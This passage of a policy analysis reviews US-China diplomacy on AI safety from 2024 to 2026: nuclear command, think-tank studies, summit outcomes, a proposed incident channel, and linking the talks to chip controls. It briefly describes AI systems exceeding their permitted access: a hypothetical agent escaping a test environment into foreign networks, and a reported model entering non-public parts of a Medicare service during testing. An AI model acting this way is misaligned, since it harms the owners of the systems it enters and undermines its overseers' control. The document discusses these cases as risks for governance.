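Before the Lima meeting, Bresnick (2024) proposed in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, the CSET study of 59 journal articles mentioned earlier, that the two countries discuss limits on AI in nuclear command and control, standards for testing military AI, and confidence-building measures. He thought binding agreements would be difficult in the political climate of June 2024. The Lima statement covers the first of these topics and is not binding, which fits his forecast.

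He searched a large database of Chinese academic journals for titles and abstracts from 2020 to 2022 containing pairs of terms such as "deterrence" and "artificial intelligence", discarded irrelevant results, and read the remaining 130 articles in full. The 59 he studied most closely discussed obstacles to military AI. Authors tied to the Chinese military wrote 20 of them, defense industry researchers 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 came from authors with no listed affiliation or from other companies and ministries.

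Many of these experts distrusted the technology, worrying that nobody could explain a model's recommendations, that enemies could corrupt its data, and that biased algorithms could raise false alarms. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so its military also lacks combat data to train models on. Bresnick's list of concerns includes the risk of using poorly explainable AI in nuclear command and control or early warning. The Lima commitment does not cover early warning, so at least some Chinese specialists had doubts about a use of AI that their government has not promised to limit.

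Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought that emerging technologies could make preemptive strikes and arms races more likely. They still wanted China to develop military AI, which they saw as its best chance of overtaking the United States. In a later opinion article, quoted in CSET's *Could AI lead to the escalation of conflict*, Bresnick wrote that many of the experts feared rapid, uncontrollable escalation and even nuclear war. He also criticized Beijing's reluctance to manage military crises with Washington.

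The study has limits, most of which Bresnick acknowledged. Some authors may not have known about secret projects, and others may have censored themselves. He treated recommendations for new technology as signs of present weakness, because open criticism of the military could harm an author's career. That is reasonable, but he may have misread some ordinary research proposals as criticism. His appendix gives the Chinese word for "deterrence" next to the English search term "nuclear weapons". If he searched for that Chinese word, he may have missed a few relevant papers, though a separate search for "weapon" and "artificial intelligence" would have caught many of them.

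Bresnick's findings show that Americans would have something to discuss with Chinese specialists. Scharre's objections in Washington overlap closely with the Chinese articles, particularly on explainability, the lack of wartime data and excessive trust in machines. Bresnick did not claim that the Chinese experts influenced their country's leaders, so his findings cannot explain why Xi agreed in Lima.

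### AI in the CSIS crisis games

The CSIS Futures Lab was less worried about AI itself. Its *Algorithmic Stability*, by Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose M. Macias III, describes two crisis games from early 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players acted for "Green State", which had to defend an ally against "Purple State", a nuclear-armed rival. Without telling the players, the organizers had scripted Purple's moves to make the crisis worse.

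The organizers randomly assigned the players to two groups. Both received the same information about the crisis and the military balance, except that only one group knew how capable Purple's AI was. In the first round, the players chose diplomatic, economic, informational or military responses to a dispute. In the second, Purple struck two of the ally's bases and killed four Green advisers. In the third, it launched mass conventional attacks, including strikes on Green's satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

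Knowing about Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to the players' overall strategy or to how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Over 60 percent of each group combined different kinds of response in the first round. The clearest difference came in the third round, when players who did not know Purple's capabilities chose more aggressive conventional attacks. They reasoned that a forceful response would make up for what they didn't know and end the fighting sooner.

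Jensen and his colleagues took the results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently destabilizing, and they advised the security community to "stop worrying about Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. The experiment cannot support so broad a conclusion. Both groups faced a rival that used AI, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing about the technology and could not show what would have happened without it. With about fifteen people in each group, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. The three researchers acknowledged that they needed more players and a comparison with a rival that had no AI.

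Their finding about ignorance is more useful for diplomacy. If not knowing a rival's AI makes commanders more aggressive, sharing information about it could reduce the danger even if neither side gives up a weapon. The Lima statement provides very little of that information. An American officer who knows that Xi will make the final decision still does not know which Chinese programs assess incoming attacks or how they would interpret the movement of a surveillance aircraft. Players in the game worried about this kind of misreading.

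Jensen and his colleagues recommended that American and Chinese officials discuss automation and escalation before a crisis over Taiwan, and that experts hold unofficial talks and exercises. They also saw a need for rules on attacking the systems a nuclear-armed state uses to process information and support decisions. A strike meant to slow a rival down could leave its leaders with outdated information, or trigger an automatic response like that of the Soviet "dead hand" nuclear launch system. Neither they nor Bresnick made such talks conditional on Chinese concessions on other issues.

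### Did the promise cost anything?

Critics have a strong case that the statement changed little. The United States had already made a wider promise, Sullivan saw no imminent risk, and neither government can verify the other's compliance. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the statement "did not amount to a formal agreement". *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip*, from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, adds that negotiators would still have to define autonomy and should ideally include every nuclear-armed state. It also argues that non-nuclear autonomous weapons would be a much harder subject.

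Still, China had never made this commitment before, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reported. Sullivan had helped negotiate the statement, so he had an interest in presenting it as an achievement. But China's failure to agree in 2023 and its refusal in Seoul support his claim that the agreement was not guaranteed. The promise may have had no military downside for Beijing but still been diplomatically difficult, if it meant taking a position that Russia opposed.

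The statement also came during an unresolved dispute over chips. Xi objected to American export controls at the same meeting, and Biden defended them. Neither government publicly made human control of nuclear weapons conditional on a trade concession, so the statement is an example of the two countries treating one narrow danger as a shared problem.

There is less evidence that the statement became a base for working-level talks. Sullivan hoped the next administration would build on it, but he told reporters in Lima that Trump's team had given no assurances. Washington and Beijing did not agree to restart official AI talks until May 2026, eighteen months later. The statement may have made that agreement easier, but it did not soon lead to a series of meetings on what human control requires.

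It is unclear whether either government has formally reaffirmed the commitment since Biden left office. In January 2026, Sullivan urged them to build on it but cited no reaffirmation, and Xi called for human control of AI in general that July. *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), from the British institute Chatham House, reported that China was still refusing to discuss the size of its arsenal before the May summit. It suggested that the two presidents could instead tell each other how they thought AI might lead to nuclear escalation.

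## How did the centers judge the return of official talks in 2026?

Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi of CSIS saw little progress on AI when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. They argued that both governments want the best AI models but fear what those models can do, and that neither has worked out how to manage this conflict at home, let alone with the other. In September the two presidents agreed to create an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on November 19, but it is unclear whether their officials held the separate round of AI talks due that month.

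### Why the talks lapsed and came back

The Trump administration showed little interest in AI safety talks in 2025. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that February that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Trump also escalated a trade war with China, and Beijing responded with export controls on rare earths, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report.

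Earlier talks had also produced little worth keeping. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or were derailed by unrelated disputes. The Geneva talks fit the first description fairly well, and the 2025 trade war was one such dispute.

New AI models gave both governments a reason to try again. Just before the Beijing summit, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Finding such flaws can help defenders repair software, but it can also help attackers break in. Chinese and American companies use some of the same software, so a single flaw could hurt both countries. Singer thought the administration was right to put AI on the agenda and that this dialogue could succeed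 where earlier ones had failed.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a less cooperative reason, saying the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead". The research organization ORF Middle East objected that the lead may narrow or disappear, and that the dialogue would change with it. Taken literally, Bessent's reasoning would give the United States less reason to talk as Chinese models became more capable, even though it would then have the most to fear from an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

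CSIS had been discussing these dangers before the summit. On February 10 it hosted a seminar on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a global assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) reports that stronger international coordination was a central theme. Xu was writing for China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, and the Chinese government favors that message. Hosting the seminar also doesn't mean that CSIS agrees with what its guests said.

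### Williams and Badgi on the Beijing summit

Williams and Badgi, of CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program, published their assessment, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, on May 20, the week after the summit. The assessment covers AI, hacking, surveillance and the war in Iran.

Williams and Badgi had expected more on AI, which many people considered a top priority before the summit. Trump's comments to reporters on Air Force One suggested that the presidents had said little about it beyond working together on shared safety standards. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said they had not discussed chip export controls. China listed an AI dialogue among the summit's results but gave no date for it, and Washington had issued no similar statement when Williams and Badgi wrote.

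American officials had said something about the talks, however. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, Bessent said in an interview during the summit that the "two AI superpowers" would begin talks and agree on a protocol. China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said on May 19 that the two countries needed to work together on developing and governing AI (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). So both governments wanted it known that they would talk, but only Beijing treated the dialogue as a formal outcome.

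According to The Wire China, American media reported that three AI topics were planned for the summit: unexpected behavior by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Neither government confirmed the list.

Williams and Badgi saw the deepest problem as a conflict of aims that predated the summit and remained after it. Each government wants its companies to have the best commercial models so that it can win the strategic competition, but those models may also create "potentially unmanageable security threats". Each must therefore weigh the risk of losing ground to its rival by delaying a model for more testing against the risk of hurrying and releasing something it cannot handle.

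Copying makes the problem worse. Three major American developers have reported "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a more advanced one. Williams and Badgi put the American lead in frontier AI at months rather than years. If a rival can copy a model's abilities that quickly, the original developer's care will not be enough to contain dangerous abilities.

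They want American agencies to work out clear positions on AI leadership, export controls and cyber threats before the government tries to deal with China on them. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* supports this advice. It lists nine American agencies and offices with some role in frontier AI, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release, or conducting diplomacy to reduce the risks. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but the process is voluntary and incomplete. China has a similar problem, with authority spread across its internet regulator, several ministries and the military.

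The CSIS analysis covers hacking at greater length than AI safety. After the summit, reporters asked Trump whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi. Trump said he had, that Xi had brought up American attacks on China, and that "what they do, we do too". Williams and Badgi called this a notable concession, because American intelligence agencies consider China the most active and persistent cyber threat to the United States.

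They gave several examples of that threat:

- The Chinese hacking campaign known as Volt Typhoon got into American energy, water and communications networks, where it could cause disruption in a future conflict.
- Another campaign, Salt Typhoon, may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. In December 2025 the administration paused plans for sanctions over it because officials feared for a trade deal.
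- In November 2025 Anthropic revealed a largely autonomous AI espionage campaign by hackers affiliated with China. They targeted 30 organizations and broke into several.

In all three cases China is the source of the danger rather than a partner in reducing it, which helps explain Williams and Badgi's low opinion of the summit. They judged it by "core disputes" such as chips and hacking, which a safety dialogue would not settle. Someone more worried about losing control of AI could reasonably give the two presidents more credit for agreeing to revive official talks after a two-year gap. Williams and Badgi do not mention loss of control or Mythos, or say what the new dialogue should cover. But they don't argue against holding it or ask Washington to withhold it until China stops its hacking.

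### What CSIS published before the September summit

AI had become more prominent in CSIS's commentary by the time Xi visited Washington. In May, Williams and Badgi complained that the presidents had touched on the subject only lightly. In a September 14 video, Scott Kennedy and Ilaria Mazzocco, who study the Chinese economy, discussed why AI safeguards "could take center stage" in the talks, according to CSIS.

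On September 21, three days before the summit, Christopher Collins and Aalok Mehta published the report *The State of AI Global Governance*, the only written piece on CSIS's September list with AI in its title. It approaches the summit through international governance, whereas Williams and Badgi started from technology competition. Kennedy's September 18 commentary, *The U.S.-China Summit: Too Big and Too Small to Fail*, and Edgard Kagan's *Xi Jinping's Return to Washington: A State Visit to Build Stability*, published September 22, are about the broader relationship.

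The change may reflect the news more than any shift in thinking at CSIS. By the summer, frontier AI risks and intellectual property protection were expected to lead the agenda, Asia Times reported. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) at the Center for European Policy Analysis, also in Washington, told readers to expect little agreement from the talks.

### The September talks and Xi's visit

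Officials discussed AI the weekend before the presidents met. Beforehand, Bessent said the United States was open to talking about shared risks, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios. Afterward he called his meeting with Vice Premier He Lifeng "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

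Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. The AI discussion was part of an eighth round of trade consultations that also covered tariffs and investment. Unlike the Geneva talks, this arrangement assigned AI to senior economic officials who met often. It also put AI safety on the same agenda as the trade disputes most likely to disrupt discussion of it.

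The presidents met on September 24, and each government published a statement two days later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compares what the two governments said about AI. The last row of the table uses Bessent's later description of the American agenda.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
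| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Specific work areas | Testing advanced models before release; human authority over important decisions | None listed |

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's own name for the dialogue suggests otherwise. The choice of term could matter if the talks produce a written commitment, because a promise about "super intelligence" might cover only the most advanced systems, while one about AI could include an ordinary program that sorts radar signals.

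China's Foreign Ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, ABC News reported. The memorandum was closer than the AI dialogue to what Gregory Allen had wanted when he disclosed the Chinese military's refusals in 2022, but the ministry did not say in its one-page statement whether the militaries would discuss AI.

Two days after the statements, a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. He said China was willing to continue it but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position after Geneva, so the bilateral talks had not replaced its broader ambitions.

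Opinions of the summit varied widely. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026), Jeffrey Prescott of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that people might remember it as a "fatal blunder" in which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the working groups and crisis channels as an effort to make stable relations last. Prescott wanted action on AI equal to the danger, while Wang was describing the arrangements for managing the relationship.

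Williams and Badgi of CSIS had said the September summit would be a "barometer" of whether the two governments could handle short-term trade problems while their delegations worked on the harder technology issues. By that standard, September was an improvement on May. Washington had publicly confirmed the dialogue, officials had held a session, and both governments had named a month for the next one. The chip and hacking disputes that Williams and Badgi cared about most were still unresolved.

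### How the incident channel might work

The channel is meant to let either government quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own AI models. If an American company's AI agent escaped its test environment and got into a Chinese power company's computers, Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and have to decide whether it was an attack. A quick message from Washington could explain what happened and help the Chinese engineers shut the agent out.

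According to EconoTimes, neither government has said who will staff the channel, which incidents each side must report, or what the other should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the channel to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He warned that one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack unless the two agree on when to report an incident and how to respond.

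A case from June 2026 shows why the threshold matters. OpenAI said that during internal training and testing, one of its models entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed records linked to individual patients. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to report the incident if the service had been Chinese. One official might see a minor intrusion with no lasting harm, while another might see an AI system that had entered a foreign government's computers without permission.

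The American government would also need to know about the incident. A company usually learns what its model has done before any official does, and it has commercial and legal reasons to investigate quietly. A channel between governments will be slow unless companies must first report incidents to their own government. Public descriptions of the channel do not mention such a requirement.

Trust would be a problem even with clear rules. A government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident. An honest report could also reveal how capable a secret model was, so officials might delay reporting an incident until they were sure the other side had noticed it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he thought distrust could limit even those.

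Misuse by non-state groups is a harder case. If criminals download an open Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital, China may not know about it. Bessent described a channel for incidents involving a country's own models, but it is unclear whether that includes copies the developer no longer controls. Misuse by non-state groups was reportedly one of the dangers that brought AI onto the agenda in May, so it would be odd for the governments to leave it out.

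The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that works on crisis communications, argued in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before an emergency happens. Officials who already know each other can agree in advance on what counts as a "serious incident", and they are more likely to believe a surprising message in an emergency.

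### Shenzhen and the November round

In a speech in New York on the 10th, Bessent said the November meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

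A week after the speech, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the AI talks. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua and Reuters mentioned no separate session of the dialogue in their accounts of the meeting. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the November exchange. On November 23 the Brookings Institution held an online event on the future of the dialogue and the incident channel, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

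The presidents discussed AI. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he meant a few promises between governments and no regulation of companies, but he did not say so.

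According to the Xinhua account edited by Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI "always" under human control. He had used similar language in his July speech in Shanghai, but this time he was speaking directly to an American president.

The most specific result came from Bessent, who described an agreement on military AI in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that they should be involved before any "major military operation". The first version is much broader, since an automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles would violate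 it but probably not the second.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | All military decisions, or only major operations |
| Role of humans | Control | Involvement |
| Who announced it | Both governments, in nearly the same words | Bessent, in an interview |

If Bessent's account is right, the new commitment covers far more military activity than the Lima statement. It may also require less of people, since an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is "involved" but has little control. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, so until Beijing itself confirms one, Bessent's description is better evidence of what Washington wanted than of what China promised.

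Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he said the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and the dispute over chips remained unresolved after the meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

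### Compared with 2024

The leading risks have changed since Geneva, though officials and analysts rank them differently.

| Risk | Officials in 2026 | Williams and Badgi |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Bessent warned of Chinese models used in attacks | Their main concern, mostly in the form of Chinese state hacking |
| Misuse by non-state groups | Reported topic for the May summit | Not discussed |
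| Loss of control | "Unexpected behaviors" a reported topic in May; Xi called for human control in November | Not named, though "unmanageable" threats could include it |
| Autonomous weapons | Reported topic in May; Bessent described an agreement in November | Not discussed |

The CSIS authors put cyberattack first, and it was also the danger that did the most to revive the talks. Cooperating on it is awkward because each government hacks the other. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported before the September summit that each country saw the other as the problem. Loss of control is easier to treat as a shared danger, since neither government would want an AI system that ignores its operators. That may be why Xi and Bessent could both talk about human control while their governments accused each other of hacking.

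There is no sign here that anyone at the centers changed their mind. Allen at CSIS and Helen Toner and Sam Bresnick at CSET were the main commentators before and after the 2024 Geneva talks, while Williams, Badgi, Collins and Mehta wrote CSIS's pieces on AI and the 2026 summits. The question had also changed. In 2024 it was whether the two governments could talk about AI at all, and by May 2026 it was whether presidents who had agreed to talk would address the hard subjects.

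By Toner's test of whether talks continue, a confirmed second session within a few months would put the new dialogue ahead of the old one, though she may judge the 2026 talks differently. Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania, writing for CSET in 2019, proposed starting with shared definitions. The new dialogue does less well by that standard, because Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed on what to call the technology or said what would count as a serious incident.

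## Can AI safety be negotiated separately from chip controls?

So far, the United States and China have largely been able to negotiate AI safety separately from chip controls. They agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, and later on an AI dialogue, without settling their dispute over chips. But each government suspects that the other's safety proposals are moves in the technology race, and that suspicion could still wreck the talks. No CSIS or CSET author discussed here has proposed easing export controls in return for safety promises. Outside the two centers, opinions range from tightening the controls during talks to trading them for a safety pact.

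### Why each government suspects the other

Washington uses chip controls to stay ahead of China in AI, and the controls affect Chinese companies. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Gregory Allen (2025) quotes the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek as saying that its problem was never money but bans on advanced chips.

Beijing calls this containment and worries that safety talks will serve the same purpose. Before the September 2026 summit, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that the talks could become another attempt to hold back the country's technological rise, according to a column in Jewish World Review. The worry has some basis. An agreement by both countries to stop building larger models, for example, would preserve the American lead.

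Some American arguments for dialogue would also alarm a Chinese official. Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who said that without dialogue the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

On the American side, Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees safety dialogues as a chance to get technology it needs to catch up. McGuire led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. His main evidence is the Geneva meeting, where the Chinese side complained about chip controls.

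Washington has also made it harder to claim that chip controls are never negotiable. In July 2025 the Trump administration lifted restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip as part of a trade arrangement with Beijing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2025). Sam Winter-Levy, the researcher in the title, thought officials were holding back new controls on chipmaking equipment because they feared restarting the trade war. Just Security, an American law and policy site, published a warning against allowing or blocking chip sales in return for soybean purchases. Chinese negotiators who have seen chip restrictions eased in trade talks have an obvious reason to ask for the same in safety talks.

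### The case for keeping them apart

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, make the clearest case for separation. They want each government to tell the other how it tests models and reduces risks, then act on its own judgment rather than negotiate. They credit this approach to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls it "parallel". A Chinese company that stops its model from helping terrorists make a biological weapon also protects Americans, whatever Washington does about chips, so Washington doesn't need to offer anything in return.

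The two authors apply the rule in both directions. They say the United States should not offer chips in return for Chinese limits on open-source models. They also say it should not use safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do, which is the job of export controls.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) rejects what he calls "chips for safety", a deal in which Washington would ease controls on advanced chips and Beijing would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer wants narrow talks on extreme risks, starting with how to test for them. He thinks this can work now because Chinese laboratories have begun to take those risks seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for them, and a cofounder of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's.

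Neither argument requires the two governments to trust each other in general, but both depend on three more limited premises:

- Both governments fear the same harm.
- They can share safety knowledge without giving away dangerous abilities.
- Beijing will keep talking while Washington restricts its chips.

Experts disagree about how much Beijing fears misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, though this looks like the easiest harm for both governments to fear. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 podcast, Sheehan suggested that Beijing worries less than Washington about attacks by foreign non-state groups and that its fears center on the United States. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, disagreed, saying that no other government he knew of planned so much for the worst case. If Sheehan is right, Washington may have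 to persuade Beijing of the danger before the two can cooperate on it.

Sharing knowledge safely is difficult because a test for a dangerous ability can also show developers how to build it. Sheehan thought the two sides could still exchange fairly general information. Singer sets more specific limits, saying that officials could discuss how to organize a "red team" (a group that tries to make a model misbehave) but should not reveal any specialist biological knowledge or the prompts the team uses to extract sensitive data.

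Access to the models themselves is harder still to negotiate. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, which could have helped both defenders and hackers in China. They would leave model access off the agenda.

The record on whether Beijing will keep talking is mixed. Gewirtz recalled that Chinese officials first gave Biden's team "the cold shoulder", partly because of export controls, but became willing to talk when they saw little downside. Unofficial talks have lasted longer. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes five years of meetings with Tsinghua University, under two American presidents and through a pandemic. But Kimmel points out that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The climate talks had nothing to do with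 Taiwan, so keeping AI talks separate from other issues may not protect them from a crisis elsewhere.

Kimmel advises leaving export controls to the economic channels that already handle them. That made sense when diplomats ran the AI talks, but since September 2026 Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng have dealt with both AI and export controls.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's security research center, offers a Chinese version of the case for negotiating AI safety separately from chip controls. Xiao thinks cooperation should exist alongside competition, and would start with misuse by non-state groups, add a technical working group on testing, and have agencies name emergency contacts before attempting a full crisis system. Xiao also criticizes Beijing for not publishing an agenda for the substantive technical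 talks it had called for.

Xiao does add that progress would be easier if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This is a very mild form of linkage, since it concerns the timing of new restrictions and doesn't require Washington to lift any existing control. It still gives Beijing a ready explanation if talks fail after a new restriction.

### The case for leverage

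McGuire agrees that the talks should cover only safety, but outside them he wants a campaign of "maximum pressure" to close every loophole in the chip controls.

He believes Chinese leaders fear falling further behind the United States more than they fear terrorists with AI, so they won't accept serious limits while they think they can catch up. He also expects that they would break an agreement if they did not fear the consequences. In spring 2026 he put China about eight months behind and estimated that its chip production that year would supply only about 2 percent of the computing power of American firms. He thinks tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then have reason to want limits on American AI, he argues, and would keep its side of a bargain because Washington's better models could detect cheating.

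McGuire rejects two alternatives. Washington could loosen the controls and hope that a stronger China behaves well, or wait for a disaster to frighten Beijing into cooperating.

His plan depends on the controls slowing China as much as he expects, and on Beijing responding to weakness by bargaining rather than retaliating, for instance with its own controls on rare earths. Washington must also still want a deal once it is far ahead, a condition his article says little about. A government with a two-year lead would have less reason to accept limits on its own models, and without those limits Beijing would gain little from signing.

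McGuire's historical example also fits his plan poorly. He writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, then produced a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months. The United States had a large nuclear lead throughout the years when negotiations failed. By his own account, a shared fright changed minds, which is closer to the path he rejects as a gamble on disaster.

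Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes other views from May 2026. Anthropic argued for tighter controls, saying that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their products and spend less time on safety. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so tighter controls would also benefit it commercially. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA Group, replied that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety talks would survive the diplomatic damage from tighter controls.

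Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks instead that Washington should consider loosening the chip controls in exchange for a safety pact, since they failed to stop China from building powerful AI.

| Author | Ease chip controls for safety promises? | Tighten controls during talks? | Main subject of talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | No | Yes | Safety only, in preparation for a later agreement |
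| Singer | No | Not discussed | Testing for extreme risks |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | No | A separate question | Exchange of technical practices |
| Xiao | Does not ask for it | Not just before a dialogue | Misuse by non-state groups, then testing |
| Mallaby | Would consider it | No | A safety pact |

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hotline for AI accidents is worth 3 to each government and costs each 1 to run. Each gains 2, so both should accept it.

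Now suppose Beijing refuses to sign unless it also gets relief from chip controls. The relief is worth 4 to Beijing, but Washington loses 5 by granting it. Washington would lose 3 on the package overall, so it refuses and neither government gets the hotline. If Washington lost only 1 by granting the relief, both governments would accept the package.

| Offer | Washington | Beijing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
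| Hotline alone | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Both accept |
| Hotline and costly relief | 3 − 1 − 5 = −3 | 3 − 1 + 4 = 6 | Washington refuses, and both get 0 |
| Hotline and cheap relief | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 + 4 = 6 | Both accept |

Washington gains 2 from the hotline, so it will accept any package in which the relief costs it less than 2.

Beijing could make the package with the relief better than no deal for both sides by adding something else, such as purchases of American soybeans. But Washington loses more from the relief than Beijing gains, so including it lowers their combined gain by one unit. If Washington gains one unit for each unit Beijing gives up, no addition can make both governments better off than the hotline alone would. Linkage is useful only when the side receiving a concession gains more from it than the other side loses.

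Much of the argument among analysts is about these numbers. McGuire thinks Washington would give up a lot by easing chip controls because doing so would help China catch up. Mallaby thinks it would give up less because China is advancing anyway. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment on the British government news site Wired-Gov, supports part of Mallaby's case, arguing that controls on chips and hardware can't by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI.

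Relief from chip controls may also be worth less to Beijing than it used to be. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded from the May summit that easing the controls was no longer a top Chinese priority. China had itself been restricting imports of American chips to push its companies toward domestic suppliers. The companies may care more about relief, because many still want Nvidia's chips, but they don't conduct the negotiations.

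### What the numbers leave out

The example treats Beijing's refusal as final, although Beijing also loses 2 if there is no hotline. Washington might therefore call its bluff. Beijing might still hold out, at a small loss, to show that it can't be ignored in later talks.

Each government also knows its own stakes better than its rival's. Beijing could exaggerate how much it needs chips, and Washington could exaggerate how much easing chip controls would hurt. They might then miss a deal that would have suited both because neither believed what the other said it could accept.

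An agreement is worth less if either side cheats. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two governments promised not to hack for commercial secrets to benefit their companies. The promise depended on proving intent, neither side trusted the other to judge it, and the agreement soon failed. A hotline is also useful only if someone answers. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary tried a crisis line to his Chinese counterpart, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The channel agreed in September 2026 could be just as unreliable. Prescott wrote that it might amount to Bessent and the vice premier picking up their phones.

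Timing makes "chips for safety" riskier for Washington than the table suggests. If Beijing abandoned a safety promise, which it could do in a day, the United States could not take back chips already running in Chinese data centers. Washington could reduce this problem by approving sales in small batches, but Beijing might then fear that the sales would stop once it had made its own concessions.

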